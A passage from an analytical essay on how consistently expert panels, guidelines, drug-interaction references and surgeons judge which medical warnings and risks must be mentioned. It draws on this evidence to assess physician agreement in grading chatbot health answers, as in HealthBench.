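In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested whether different panels of experts would produce the same ratings. They studied two procedures, coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart through surgery or by opening the artery from inside) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers randomly drew three panels of nine for each procedure, keeping the mix of backgrounds the same. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

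The researchers then compared the panels' verdicts on overuse (is the procedure inappropriate for this patient?) and underuse (is it necessary?). They didn't assess necessity for hysterectomy. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how often a second panel would confirm a first panel's "inappropriate" or "necessary":

| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa | Confirmed by a second panel |
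| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revascularisation inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 | about 55% |
| Revascularisation necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 | about 89% to 94% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 | about 69% to 82% |

The panels agreed slightly more often about which revascularisations were inappropriate than about which were necessary, but kappa was much lower. The likely reason is that "inappropriate" was a rare verdict. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

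chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.95 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.90

Two panels that each call a share p of scenarios inappropriate will agree by chance p² + (1 − p)² of the time. This equals 0.90 when p is about 5.5%. The panels disagreed on 5% of scenarios, so if they were equally strict, each called 2.5% inappropriate that the other didn't. Both therefore called the remaining 3% inappropriate, or 55% of the scenarios that each panel rated that way. The same calculation for necessity gives a p of either 34% or 66%, and these two values produce the range in the table. These estimates assume that the kappas and the agreement rates describe the same verdicts, and that the panels were equally strict, though they were not quite.

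A kappa of 0.83 is far higher than the kappas for individual clinicians grading chatbot answers, such as 0.38 for HealthBench. This suggests that a well-run panel's list of necessary care depends little on who is on the panel, at least for this procedure.

#### What happened to real patients

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's ratings to the records of patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% across panels, meaning the highest share was double the lowest. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%.

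These percentages are relative, so the smaller variation for necessity doesn't by itself make it the safer verdict. A small relative difference in a common verdict can affect more people than a large one in a rare verdict. If one panel called 1.6% of operations inappropriate, as in the bypass study, and another called twice as many inappropriate, their totals would differ by 1.6 patients in every hundred. If one panel called 83% of operations necessary, and that was the full 20% higher than another panel's share, the second panel would have called about 69% necessary, a difference of 14 patients in every hundred. These aren't the actual numbers, because the bypass study covered different patients.

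Shekelle and colleagues call the method "far from perfect". They think the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients, but say the criteria should not be the only basis for directing an individual patient's care.

#### Panels agree more than their members do

Two panels can agree closely even when the members of each panel don't. If nine independent raters each have a reliability of only 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.83. This is only a rough guide, because panellists' final ratings aren't independent after they have all attended the same meeting, and the yes-or-no verdict is based on a median, not an average. But it shows that two panels could reach nearly the same list even if any two of their members, questioned separately before the meeting, agreed no better than HealthBench's physicians.

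*Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* compared ordinary physicians with a later American panel. As a group, the physicians reached the panel's verdict on 57 of 68 indications (84%), including 34 of the 36 that the panel considered appropriate. But the physicians did not agree among themselves on 16 of those 36, and weighted kappa between individual physicians and the panel ranged from 0.05, hardly better than chance, to 0.76, which indicates close agreement.

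Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) also found that practising physicians mostly agreed with experts, in this case about when to X-ray the heart's arteries (coronary angiography) after a heart attack. Physicians in New York and those employed by health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also provide care, rated angiography less appropriate than other physicians did.

If one panel decides that a warning is required, another panel would probably decide the same. But a patient who takes a chatbot's answer to their own doctor gets one person's opinion, and that doctor might think nothing is missing.

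#### Later studies

Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*, reviewed 37 studies of the method. They report kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between panels for bypass surgery and hysterectomy. The range and procedures are almost the same as in the 1998 results, so these kappas probably come largely from the same panels. The review therefore adds little independent evidence of reproducibility between panels. Shekelle is also one of the review's authors.

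The review's figures for test-retest reliability, or how well ratings match when the same raters repeat them, are more useful. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.81 for four operations, including hip and knee replacement, so some verdicts change even when the same experts rate again. The agreement of 0.83 between panels on necessary revascularisation is slightly above that range, so it may be about as good as the method can get.

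### Does the discussion improve judgement?

Critics of expert panels worry that a meeting produces conformity, which looks like agreement in the final ratings. For example, a panellist who rated a scenario 2 may find that seven colleagues rated it 8. The panellist may then change the rating to 5 to end the argument, because defending the 2 takes effort and perhaps some courage.

Defenders reply that panellists disagree for different reasons, and that discussion should resolve only some of these disagreements. A moderator should try to clear up those that arise because a term is unclear or because one member knows of a new study that the others haven't read. But if the members know the same facts and still read the evidence differently, or have had different experiences with patients, the moderator should leave the disagreement alone. Rey Valcarcel and colleagues say that the method is meant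 to detect consensus rather than obtain it. The members rate privately after the meeting, and "uncertain" is an acceptable result.

These safeguards help, but they can't rule out conformity, since someone who gives way in a meeting may well keep the new rating in private. The three-panel experiment is better evidence, because if persuasive individuals were deciding the verdicts, panels with different members should have reached different ones. The kappa of 0.83 for necessary revascularisation suggests that such individuals had little influence there. But on hysterectomy, one pair of panels agreed on only 70% of scenarios, and chance or a few forceful members could have produced much of that disagreement.

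Another replication tested the effect of the meeting. Three panels met in the usual way and a fourth did everything by mail, again for revascularisation and hysterectomy. The researchers tried this partly because guidelines go out of date quickly and collecting experts' judgements is expensive. Any two panels will differ somewhat, so the three ordinary panels are needed to show how much panels differ even when they all meet. Only a difference beyond that between the mail panel and the others can be attributed to the lack of a meeting.

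Repeating a panel can't reveal mistakes that all the panels share. Every panel in the 1998 study drew on the same nominated experts, and the specialties represented on a panel can also shift its ratings. *Appropriateness in Patient Care*, a critical discussion of the method, reports that only 10% of the studies available to the early panels on four of the procedures were based on randomised trials, and that the RAND researchers hadn't tried to score the quality of the literature. A rating of 9 might therefore rest on several good trials or on a habit that the whole profession shares.

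The best reply to this is that patients seem to do better when their care matches the ratings. Lawson and colleagues report this association for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart. The evidence is observational, because it would be hard to justify withholding an operation that a panel considers necessary to test the ratings. Patients who didn't get the operation may have already been frailer, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

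### From procedures to warnings

The panels in these experiments rated operations, and the 0.83 for necessity comes from only one type of procedure. A panel's ratings of warnings could be much less reproducible. Most of the method would still be easy to adapt, and two parts would be especially useful.

A panel asked whether an answer about poor blood flow in the legs needs an emergency warning could split simply because its members were imagining different patients. A RAND/UCLA panel would get a separate scenario for each patient: someone whose calves have ached on long walks for a year, someone whose leg went cold this morning, and someone who hasn't said when the trouble started. The panellists might all consider the warning necessary for the second person and disagree only about the third. Comparing the ratings would also show how much of the disagreement comes from missing information,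 which the HealthBench data leave unclear.

The separate vote on necessity distinguishes warnings that an answer may include from those it must include, but the conditions for necessity would need some changes. For an operation, "a reasonable chance of benefit" refers to a patient who already has the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand people who ask about leg symptoms will suffer a sudden loss of blood flow. The warning then has almost no chance of helping any particular reader, but it could save that one person's leg. A panellist who applied the condition literally would vote against requiring the warning, while one who thought about the rare reader would vote for it. They would appear to disagree about medicine when they had only read the condition differently, so the instructions would have to say whether the benefit is for the average reader or for the reader in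 danger.

Each added warning also makes the others easier to miss, whereas these procedures can mostly be judged separately. A panel can rate a bypass operation for one kind of patient without considering the rest of its list. Many warnings will seem worth including when judged alone, because each adds only a sentence and perhaps some worry. But an answer with 30 warnings approved this way might be so long that the reader misses the one about the cold leg. A panel on warnings would therefore also have to rate the finished list, or work within a limit on its length.

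## Warnings that professional sources list differently: back pain, drug interactions and surgical risks

Professional bodies have published many lists of warnings, including signs that back pain may have a dangerous cause, drugs that patients shouldn't take together, and risks that surgeons should mention before operating. These lists often differ a great deal, but they are imperfect evidence of what experts think. When a warning is missing from a list, the writers may have rejected it, never considered it, or covered it in other words.

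### Red flags for back pain

Doctors find no underlying disease in about 85% to 90% of people with back pain. A few of the others have cancer, a fracture, an infection or cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can permanently damage bladder control. To find these patients, doctors look for red flags, which are signs such as unexplained weight loss that should prompt a search for serious disease.

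Guidelines differ even on what a red flag is. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* (Storari, Piai and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in seven guidelines and seven reviews of guidelines. All the definitions describe a clue to possible serious disease that calls for investigation or referral, but there is no consensus on which symptoms qualify or what to do after finding one. The standard definition the paper proposes describes red flags as "specific signs or symptoms" and then gives risk factors for cancer as examples, although a risk factor such as age is neither. Storari and colleagues also acknowledge that a red flag doesn't show how urgently the patient needs to be seen.

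The lists vary more than the definitions. Fifteen national guidelines and one European guideline on low back pain, published between 2000 and 2015, contain 46 different red flags for cancer, fracture, infection and cauda equina syndrome. All 16 include a history of cancer, and 13 include unexplained weight loss. But nine of the 14 flags for cancer appear in only one guideline each. For example, only the German guideline lists reduced appetite, and only the Dutch one lists general malaise. Five of the 11 flags for fracture also appear only once.

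These counts depend on how different two flags must be to count as separate. One guideline lists "intense night pain", another "unbearable night and rest pain", and a third pain at night that lying face down doesn't relieve. Counting these as one flag makes the guidelines look more alike. None of the 16 guidelines defines precisely when a flag is present. Where older age is a flag for fracture, the threshold ranges from 50 to over 70, so a 60-year-old with back pain has a red flag in some countries but not in others.

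Copying may also partly explain why most guidelines share certain flags. At least half of the guidelines chose their flags based on earlier guidelines or on consensus. If a committee starts from an older list that includes weight loss, its decision to keep weight loss is weaker evidence than the judgment of a RAND/UCLA panel that had no contact with the other panels.

#### Evidence for individual flags

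Few of the flags have good evidence, and only the French guideline gave figures for how accurately individual flags detect disease. For cancer, one systematic review found acceptable evidence for only one flag, a history of cancer, which raises the probability that cancer is causing the patient's back pain from 0.7% to 33% (95% confidence interval 22% to 46%). Even this flag is crude, because it treats all past cancers alike, though breast cancer three years ago is more worrying than leukaemia more than twenty years ago. *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines lack empirical support* (Verhagen, Downie and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the evidence for cancer flags in general.

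Severe trauma, steroid use, older age, and a bruise or graze each raise the probability of fracture from 4% to between 9% and 62%. The first three are among the most common flags in the guidelines, but none lists a bruise or graze. Researchers had never tested the accuracy of eight of the 14 cancer flags and six of the 11 fracture flags.

An untested red flag may still be useful. About 0.04% of people who see a primary care doctor for back pain have cauda equina syndrome, so a study would need around 25,000 patients to include ten cases. Guideline committees have to decide whether to mention numbness around the groin long before anyone could run such a study, and missing a case can cause permanent harm. It makes sense for them to rely on expert judgement, but different committees will reach different conclusions.

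Longer lists also flag more people who have nothing seriously wrong. Up to 80% of primary care patients with back pain may have at least one red flag. Of 1,000 patients, roughly 50 have one of the four serious conditions, nearly all of them fractures. If 800 patients have a flag, at least 750 have none of the four conditions. Scanning everyone with a flag would expose many to unnecessary radiation, worry and treatment.

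Combinations of flags may work better than single flags. In an Australian study of 1,172 patients, the probability of a fracture was 90% when any three of four flags were present: female sex, age over 70, severe trauma and prolonged steroid use. But few patients had such combinations, and the confidence interval runs from 34% to 99%. The European guideline recommends further investigation when a patient has several flags, and says it may be needed for a single flag. Most other guidelines treat one flag as enough. Two doctors could therefore accept the same list and still disagree about whether to tell a patient "see a doctor if any of these applies to you".

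### Which drug interactions are major?

Pharmacists and doctors look up drug interactions in reference works that grade how serious each combination is. According to the National Academies, Jacob Abarca of the University of Arizona found that these references often differ on which interactions matter most. In autumn 2001, four references used in the United States together listed 406 interactions as major. Only 9 (2.2%) were listed as major in all four, and 291 (71.7%) in just one.

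The remaining 106 were in two or three references. A "major" rating in one reference would also appear in a second between about 20% and 38% of the time, depending on how many of the 106 were in two references and how many were in three.

The intraclass correlation was −0.092. It would have been higher if the comparison had included drug pairs that no reference lists as major, just as adding obviously unnecessary warnings to a list raises kappa.

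Later comparisons also found limited overlap. *Comparison of critical drug-drug interaction listings* (Olvey, Clauschee and Malone, 2010) checked the critical interactions on a US Department of Veterans Affairs list against two commercial references. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* compared the British National Formulary (BNF), the French *Thesaurus* and the American Micromedex. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases on drugs taken with blood thinners.

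| Sources compared | Interactions counted | In the top severity group in every source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four American references, 2001 | 406 rated major by at least one | 9 (2%) |
| Veterans Affairs list and two references | 982 critical on the Veterans Affairs list | 136 (14%) |
| BNF, *Thesaurus* and Micromedex | 6,970 listed by all three | 1,768 (25%) |
| Three databases, blood thinners | 107 listed by all three | 10 (9%) |

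The percentages don't show whether agreement has improved, because each row starts from a different set of interactions. The last two rows leave out any interaction that one of the sources doesn't list, which excludes many. According to the preprint of the three-reference comparison, only 13.5% of the 51,481 interacting pairs in the BNF also appear in both of the other references.

#### Different thresholds, different advice

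Some of the disagreement is about what counts as serious. The BNF rates about a quarter of its interactions severe, while Micromedex puts 72% of its own in its top two grades, "contraindicated" and "major". *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found a proportionally wider gap between two other references. Stockley's rated 37.4% of the interactions found in the study severe, while MediQ rated only 0.9% severe. This resembles the psychiatrists' marks for disclaimers, where one rater was much stricter than the other two.

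But a difference in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. If MediQ only had a higher threshold, Stockley's should have rated all ten of MediQ's severe interactions as severe too, but three of them weren't in Stockley's results at all. Of the 1,684 interactions found in at least one of the study's three references, only 318 (18.9%) were in all three.

In the comparison on blood thinners, the three databases mostly differed in their advice as well as their labels. They gave the same severity rating for 39 of the 107 shared interactions and recommended the same kind of action for only 35. One database rates the combination of apixaban, a blood thinner, and diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, as major, another as moderate and the third as minor. A grader using the first database might well look for a strong warning in an answer about these two drugs, while a grader using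 the third might consider the same warning excessive.

#### Why not list everything?

The cautious response to this disagreement would be to include every interaction that at least one reference considers major. That works reasonably well in a book that people consult when they have a question, but badly in pharmacy and hospital software, because each alert interrupts whoever is entering the prescription.

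Many of these alerts don't help. A doctor may already know about the interaction and be checking the patient's blood, or the patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble. The doctor then overrides the alert by clicking past it. After dozens of these, the doctor learns that alerts rarely matter and may start to dismiss them unread, including important ones. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

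Suppose a system shows 200 drug interaction alerts a day, 5 of them important, and busy staff act on one in ten without being able to tell which ones matter. On average, they act on one important alert every two days. Now suppose a shorter list produces 10 alerts a day, including only 4 of the important ones, and staff take them seriously enough to act on nine in ten. They then act on 3.6 important alerts a day, about seven times as many, even though the shorter list leaves one out. These numbers are invented, and how much attention improves when alerts are rarer would have to be measured, but they show how adding a true warning can make patients less safe.

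Researchers have therefore asked expert panels to select the interactions that matter most. In *Identification of serious drug-drug interactions*, Malone, Abarca and colleagues used a panel of two physicians, two clinical pharmacists and a specialist in interactions to list clinically important interactions that community pharmacies were likely to meet and their computers could detect. The researchers reviewed the references and the published literature, and clinical aspects of the interactions were rated on scales from 1 to 10.

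A panel like this has to consider how common a combination is as well as how dangerous. It may leave off a lethal combination that pharmacists almost never see and keep a less dangerous one that they see every week. The experts didn't necessarily consider an interaction harmless if they left it off the short list. Because there was only one panel of five, we also can't tell whether five other experts would have chosen the same interactions.

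Hospitals can also test alerts before switching them on. In one hospital study, researchers worked out which alerts the software would have produced, then gave an expert panel 13 of them along with information about the patients. The experts could therefore consider whether each warning would have been useful to that patient's doctor, which a grade in a reference work can't show.

### What surgeons write on the consent form

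Before an operation, surgeons explain its risks and record them on a consent form, which the patient signs. McManus and Wheatley (2003), in *Consent and complications*, asked British surgeons how often they discussed the possible complications of keyhole gallbladder removal with patients, and found that disclosure varied widely between surgeons. Some of the variation might have been appropriate, because surgeons see different patients.

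Sebastian, Wyld and Morgan (2023), in *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery*, ruled out differences between patients as an explanation by giving 86 doctors the same case, a 38-year-old woman with suspected appendicitis who was about to have her appendix removed by keyhole surgery. The doctors wrote down the risks they would put on her consent form. They listed an average of 11.3 risks, with a range of 4 to 23.

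| Risk | Doctors who listed it, out of 86 |
| --- | --- |
| Bleeding | 85 |
| Infection | 83 |
| Blood clots | 70 |
| Removal of part of the bowel | 56 |
| Stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste) | 45 |
| Death | 20 |
| Stroke | 6 |
| Adverse drug reaction | 4 |

The full results cover 28 risks, enough to estimate how similar two doctors' forms would be. Two forms would share about 7 risks on average, so a second doctor would list roughly 62% of the risks that the first had listed. The two doctors would agree on whether to list a risk in 69% of the 28 cases. Chance-corrected agreement is about 0.35, close to the 0.38 for HealthBench's physicians, though the tasks were very different.

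This probably understates how far the doctors agree, because they were writing from memory and some used broader terms than others. Forty doctors listed "anaesthetic risk", and some may have meant this to include breathing problems, which 25 listed separately. A doctor who didn't write "stroke" might also have agreed, if asked, that it belonged on the form. NOHARM's panel avoided this problem by rating a ready-made list.

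Answers also varied with experience. Only 3 of the 24 consultants, the most senior doctors, listed a stoma, compared with 28 of the 46 middle-grade doctors and 13 of the 16 most junior. Sebastian and colleagues report that trainees listed 3.6 times more risks than consultants, but this can't be right. The overall average was 11.3 risks, so consultants would have averaged 3.9, yet every doctor in the survey listed at least 4. The 3.6 is probably the difference between the two averages, which would be about 8.7 risks for consultants and 12.3 for trainees.

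#### Why the surgeons differed

Sebastian and colleagues also interviewed 12 surgeons, some of whom disagreed about what a patient needs to hear. One listed death as a risk on every form because most of the operations used general anaesthesia, which carries a small risk. A consultant said that anyone who listed death for a young person having their appendix removed "maybe shouldn't be doing surgery". The same consultant wouldn't mention a risk of 0.05%, reasoning that a surgeon would never see it happen in their career.

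Surgeons who reason this way judge what matters by their own experience. A risk of 0.05% is 1 in 2,000, so a surgeon who performs the operation 1,000 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the complication. If 100 surgeons each perform it 1,000 times, about 50 patients will be harmed. In the interviews, surgeons who had looked after patients with a damaged bile duct, a rare complication of gallbladder surgery, were more open about how serious it can be.

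Senior surgeons gave a better reason for not mentioning the risk of a stoma. The possibility frightens people, and someone with uncomplicated appendicitis might refuse a useful operation because of something very unlikely to happen. Sebastian and colleagues reply that if the possibility would change the patient's decision, it matters to the patient, and the surgeon should discuss it.

Some gaps on consent forms don't reflect a considered opinion. Only 12 of the 86 doctors mentioned antibiotics or other treatment without surgery, although professional guidance tells surgeons to discuss reasonable alternatives. Loughran's *A review of current surgical consent practices* covers forms from 123 real operations of six kinds. Only 20% of the complications mentioned for each operation were on more than three quarters of the forms. Concentric Health's *Research and evidence* adds that emergency exploratory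 surgery on the abdomen carried a 14% chance of death, but only 28% of the forms for it recorded that risk. The other surgeons are unlikely to have considered the risk too small to mention, and some may have discussed it without writing it down.

Hospitals can get the forms to list the same risks without changing surgeons' opinions. In *Improving Risk Documentation in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, none of 46 handwritten forms contained every risk on a list drawn up beforehand, and only 29 mentioned a hernia. After the hospital introduced a pre-printed form, all 23 forms that the researchers checked mentioned a hernia, though the surgeons may have disagreed as much as before about whether to warn of it.

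### What doctors would say and what patients would want to know

UK law has changed on when failing to warn a patient counts as a fault. According to Brodies' *Explaining the risks*, the older rule came from *Sidaway*, a 1985 case in which the House of Lords left the question largely to the medical profession. A doctor who hadn't mentioned a risk could defend that decision by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion would also have left it out.

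This professional standard doesn't require doctors to agree, and disagreement, if anything, helps a doctor who didn't mention a risk. Only 20 of the 86 doctors in the appendix survey listed death, so a surgeon who left it out could have pointed to the other 66. A surgeon who didn't mention a stoma could likewise have pointed to the 41 doctors who left it out, even though slightly more than half had listed it.

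The rule changed with the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. During a vaginal birth, women with diabetes have a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk because, according to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor thought most women would then choose a caesarean, which was not in their interests. Shoulder dystocia occurred, and her son was born with serious disabilities.

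The court found in her favour. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a summary for lawyers, says that courts, not experts, have to decide whether a treatment option should have been discussed.

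The two standards can differ widely, as the doctor's reason for saying nothing shows. If most women would choose a different kind of birth after hearing about the risk, they evidently consider it significant, which is a strong argument for telling them under the new standard. The senior surgeons' reason for not mentioning a stoma has the same weakness.

#### Limits on physician consensus

Courts and patients still need doctors to supply many of the facts, such as how common shoulder dystocia is and what a caesarean involves. But doctors have no special authority over how much a patient should care about those facts, so even a unanimous panel of doctors can be wrong about whether a warning is required.

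In the appendix survey, only 1 of the 86 doctors recorded a possible effect on future fertility. A panel of these doctors writing a rubric would almost certainly have left the warning out, and an answer that omitted it would have lost no marks for completeness. But the patient was 38, and a woman of that age who hoped to have a child might care more about her fertility than about any other risk on the form. Whether she should have been told depends on how likely the effect is, which doctors can estimate, and on how much it would matter to her, which they would have to ask her.

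Doctors cannot leave out a risk just because it falls below some percentage. Wheeler (2012), in *The numeric threshold for the disclosure of risk*, calls the belief in such a cut-off common and mistaken. Sebastian and colleagues cite a 2015 case in which the court concluded that a hospital should have discussed a risk of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that the defendant put at 1 in 50,000.

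The patient's standard is harder to apply, though. One consultant complained to Sebastian and colleagues that it is very hard to define what a reasonable patient should know, and that surgeons might have to discuss an almost endless number of risks in a short appointment. Patients also differ. Of 50 people interviewed after heart surgery, 21 said they had wanted no information about risks. Replacing doctors' opinions with patients' opinions therefore doesn't produce a single agreed list.

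Claims about consent have become more common since the ruling, rising from 3.6% of NHS general surgery claims in 2011–2015 to 7.9% in 2016–2020. The number of these claims rose from 201 to 287, but part of the increase in their share comes from a fall in total claims. If the number had stayed at 201, the share would still have risen to 5.5%. The data also count claims by filing date, so some of the later ones may concern operations from before the ruling. They can't show whether surgeons' explanations got worse or whether patients and lawyers became more willing to complain about them.

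### Core information sets

A core information set is a short list of facts that patients and professionals have agreed should come up before a particular treatment. *Core information sets for informed consent to surgical interventions* (Main, McNair and colleagues, 2017) describes these facts as baseline information, to which the surgeon is expected to add whatever else matters to the individual patient. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to agreeing on core lists in health research, gives two reasons for having a set: surgeons vary in what they tell patients, and too much technical detail can overwhelm people and make them more anxious.

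Researchers usually build core information sets with a Delphi survey. *Development of a core information set for colorectal cancer surgery* drew its candidate items from published reviews and patient interviews. Ninety professionals and 97 patients who had had the operation then rated each item's importance on a nine-point scale. The set was chosen at a final meeting.

Giving patients a vote brings the result closer to the standard in *Montgomery*, but these patients may not have been typical. Only 97 of the 267 invited replied, and all of them had survived the operation. They already knew how it had turned out, unlike a patient deciding whether to have surgery. The final meeting was open to people attending an international colorectal conference, so patients may have had less influence at that stage.

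Keeping the lists short has also proved difficult. *Informing Decision‐Making About Caesarean Birth* began with 108 items, which a group of 360 parents, people planning a pregnancy and maternity professionals rated in 2024. The first round added three items and removed none. In the second, 188 participants agreed that 73 items were important enough to include and that only one should be left out, but they reached no consensus on the other 37.

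Explaining 73 items at half a minute each would take more than 36 minutes, but the study's emergency category covers births that have to happen within 30 minutes. The researchers held four more meetings, with 36 participants, to agree on a set of items to discuss during pregnancy, when there is more time.

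## Differences between specialties and professions

If experts' views depend on their specialty, whoever picks the experts also influences which warnings a rubric requires. In panel studies, people who provide an operation or other treatment tend to rate it higher than other panelists do. HealthBench's data show almost no effect of specialty, but the comparison was of a different kind and the test was weak.

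### Who rates a procedure more highly?

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed 22 studies that compared members of the same panel and 30 that compared whole panels. They found that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to consider it more appropriate than those who don't. Specialty was the only characteristic with a general effect, and they saw no clear pattern between countries.

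*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared how two nine-member panels, one made up entirely of chiropractors and the other including medical doctors as well, rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate manipulation appropriate, but both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate. With only one panel of each kind, some of the difference could be chance, since even panels with the same mix of specialties can disagree about many scenarios, as the three hysterectomy panels did.

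*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) is the most relevant study for required warnings, as it covers necessity as well as appropriateness. It compares how the three vascular surgeons and six other physicians on a RAND panel had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Over 782 scenarios, the surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 and the other physicians' averaged 4.5. Over the 221 scenarios that the panel also rated for necessity, the average necessity ratings were 6.8 and 5.8. The gap was wider for necessity, though the two sets of scenarios weren't the same.

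A panel's median can hide a gap like this. Suppose three surgeons each rate an operation 8 for necessity and six other physicians each rate it 6. The median is 6, and the ratings don't count as formal disagreement. If the panel had five surgeons and four other physicians with the same opinions, the median would be 8. Herrin and colleagues conclude that the split within the RAND panel explains why its ratings differed so much from the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' societies.

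#### Dutch surgeons and cardiologists

Rigter, Meijler and colleagues (1997), in *Indications for coronary revascularisation*, give a more detailed breakdown for the Dutch heart panel whose consistency McDonnell and colleagues studied. Six of its members were surgeons who performed bypass operations, and six were cardiologists who performed angioplasty, which opens the artery from inside. The researchers asked them for their personal judgement and told them not to represent their specialty. Here is how the two groups rated each procedure when the alternative was treatment without a procedure:

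| Rating | Surgeons | Cardiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass appropriate | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Bypass inappropriate | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| Angioplasty appropriate | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| Angioplasty inappropriate | 59.1% | 48.8% |

Each group rated its own procedure more favourably, but they disagreed much more about angioplasty than about bypass. In direct comparisons of the two procedures, the surgeons favoured bypass by about 0.3 to 0.9 points on the nine-point scale, depending on the patient's condition. The gap reached 1.5 to 2 points for some patients with only one diseased artery, but was generally small for patients with three diseased arteries or a narrowed left main artery.

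A gap of 2 points doesn't necessarily change the verdict. The panel preferred angioplasty in about 82% of the one-artery cases in which it favoured a procedure. Many of the surgeons may have shared that preference but held it less strongly. The panel met the formal definition of disagreement in only 3.2% of all comparisons.

Panellists' individual style also affected their ratings. Rigter and colleagues ranked the 12 panellists by how highly they rated each procedure. Eight ranked higher for their own specialty's procedure than for the other specialty's, two ranked higher for the other specialty's, and two ranked the same for both. A cardiologist and a surgeon were the keenest on procedures in general, and another cardiologist and another surgeon were the least keen.

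The published significance tests make the effect of specialty look more certain than it is. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, note that researchers in this field often treat every rating as independent, even when one person gave hundreds of them. The Dutch results for angioplasty have p values below 0.001, but they come from 12 people. A rank test that uses the difference between each panellist's two ranks, and so counts each person once, gives a p value of about 0.09. The effect is probably still real, because so many other panels show it.

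#### General practitioners and mental health professionals

Carpenter and colleagues used a much larger sample and a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. In England, 263 general practitioners (GPs) and 83 mental health professionals, divided into 20 groups, rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Ratings differed most between the professions and only slightly by age and sex.

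In the first round, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals did. They rated behavioural therapy 0.6 points lower, but antidepressants and a brief form of psychodynamic therapy 0.3 points higher. Recruitment probably explains some of this, because one of the two sources of mental health professionals was the database of an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists.

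Even the gap of 1.2 points is a weak guide to how any two individuals' ratings will differ. Ratings of a scenario still have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points after the model accounts for profession. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mental health professional would rate cognitive behavioural therapy above a randomly chosen GP about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions didn't differ.

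A second round of ratings did little to bring the professions together, although participants had by then seen their group's ratings and most groups had met to discuss them. Participants moved about 0.3 points towards their group's median for each point that separated them from it. But the mental health professionals also shifted slightly further in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than the GPs did. Together, these shifts would narrow the gap between the professions on that therapy from 1.2 points to about 1.0. For brief psychodynamic therapy, the same calculation widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4.

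### What HealthBench can show about specialty

HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas looked for an effect of specialty in two ways. The first test concerns the subject of the conversation. A language model, GPT OSS, sorted the conversations into 26 medical specialties, and the researchers compared how often graders split in each:

| Specialty of the case | Cases | Split |
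| --- | --- | --- |
| Family medicine | 6,011 | 20.8% |
| Emergency medicine | 3,331 | 24.1% |
| Ophthalmology | 508 | 25.0% |
| Vascular surgery | 44 | 31.8% |

The specialties differed slightly more than chance would predict (F = 1.90, p = 0.005), but none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was significant. In a sample this large, that F value means specialty explains only about 0.15% of the variance in splits. Vascular surgery has the highest rate, but it is based on only 14 split cases.

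The 300 null results are less informative than they seem, because the test requires a much larger difference for significance when it makes so many comparisons. The gap between emergency and family medicine is about 3.6 standard errors if the cases are independent. That would be highly significant as a single comparison but is roughly at the cut-off for 300. However, the cases aren't independent, since each conversation supplied about eight of them. If the overall test ignored this, its p value of 0.005 is also too small.

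The second test was whether physicians disagree more or less often when one of them is grading within their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable effect (β = 0.012, p = 0.40), with an estimated change of about 1% in the odds of disagreement. But HealthBench's graders are anonymous, so the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the most common specialty among the other cases that physician graded. On average, this specialty accounted for only 42% of a physician's cases.

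Family and internal medicine together make up 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist who graded a broad mixture of them could easily be labeled "family medicine". The test would then treat a question about heart failure as outside that person's field. The conversation labels are also uncertain, because a question about chest pain in pregnancy could reasonably go under cardiology, obstetrics or emergency medicine.

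Errors like these hide real effects. As an invented example, suppose that only 40% of the verdicts labelled "own specialty" really were, and that 10% of the other verdicts were too. The test would then show less than a third of the true difference. Borgohain and Mariathas themselves call the test underpowered and say it could have missed a true effect.

### Why the panels and HealthBench give different answers

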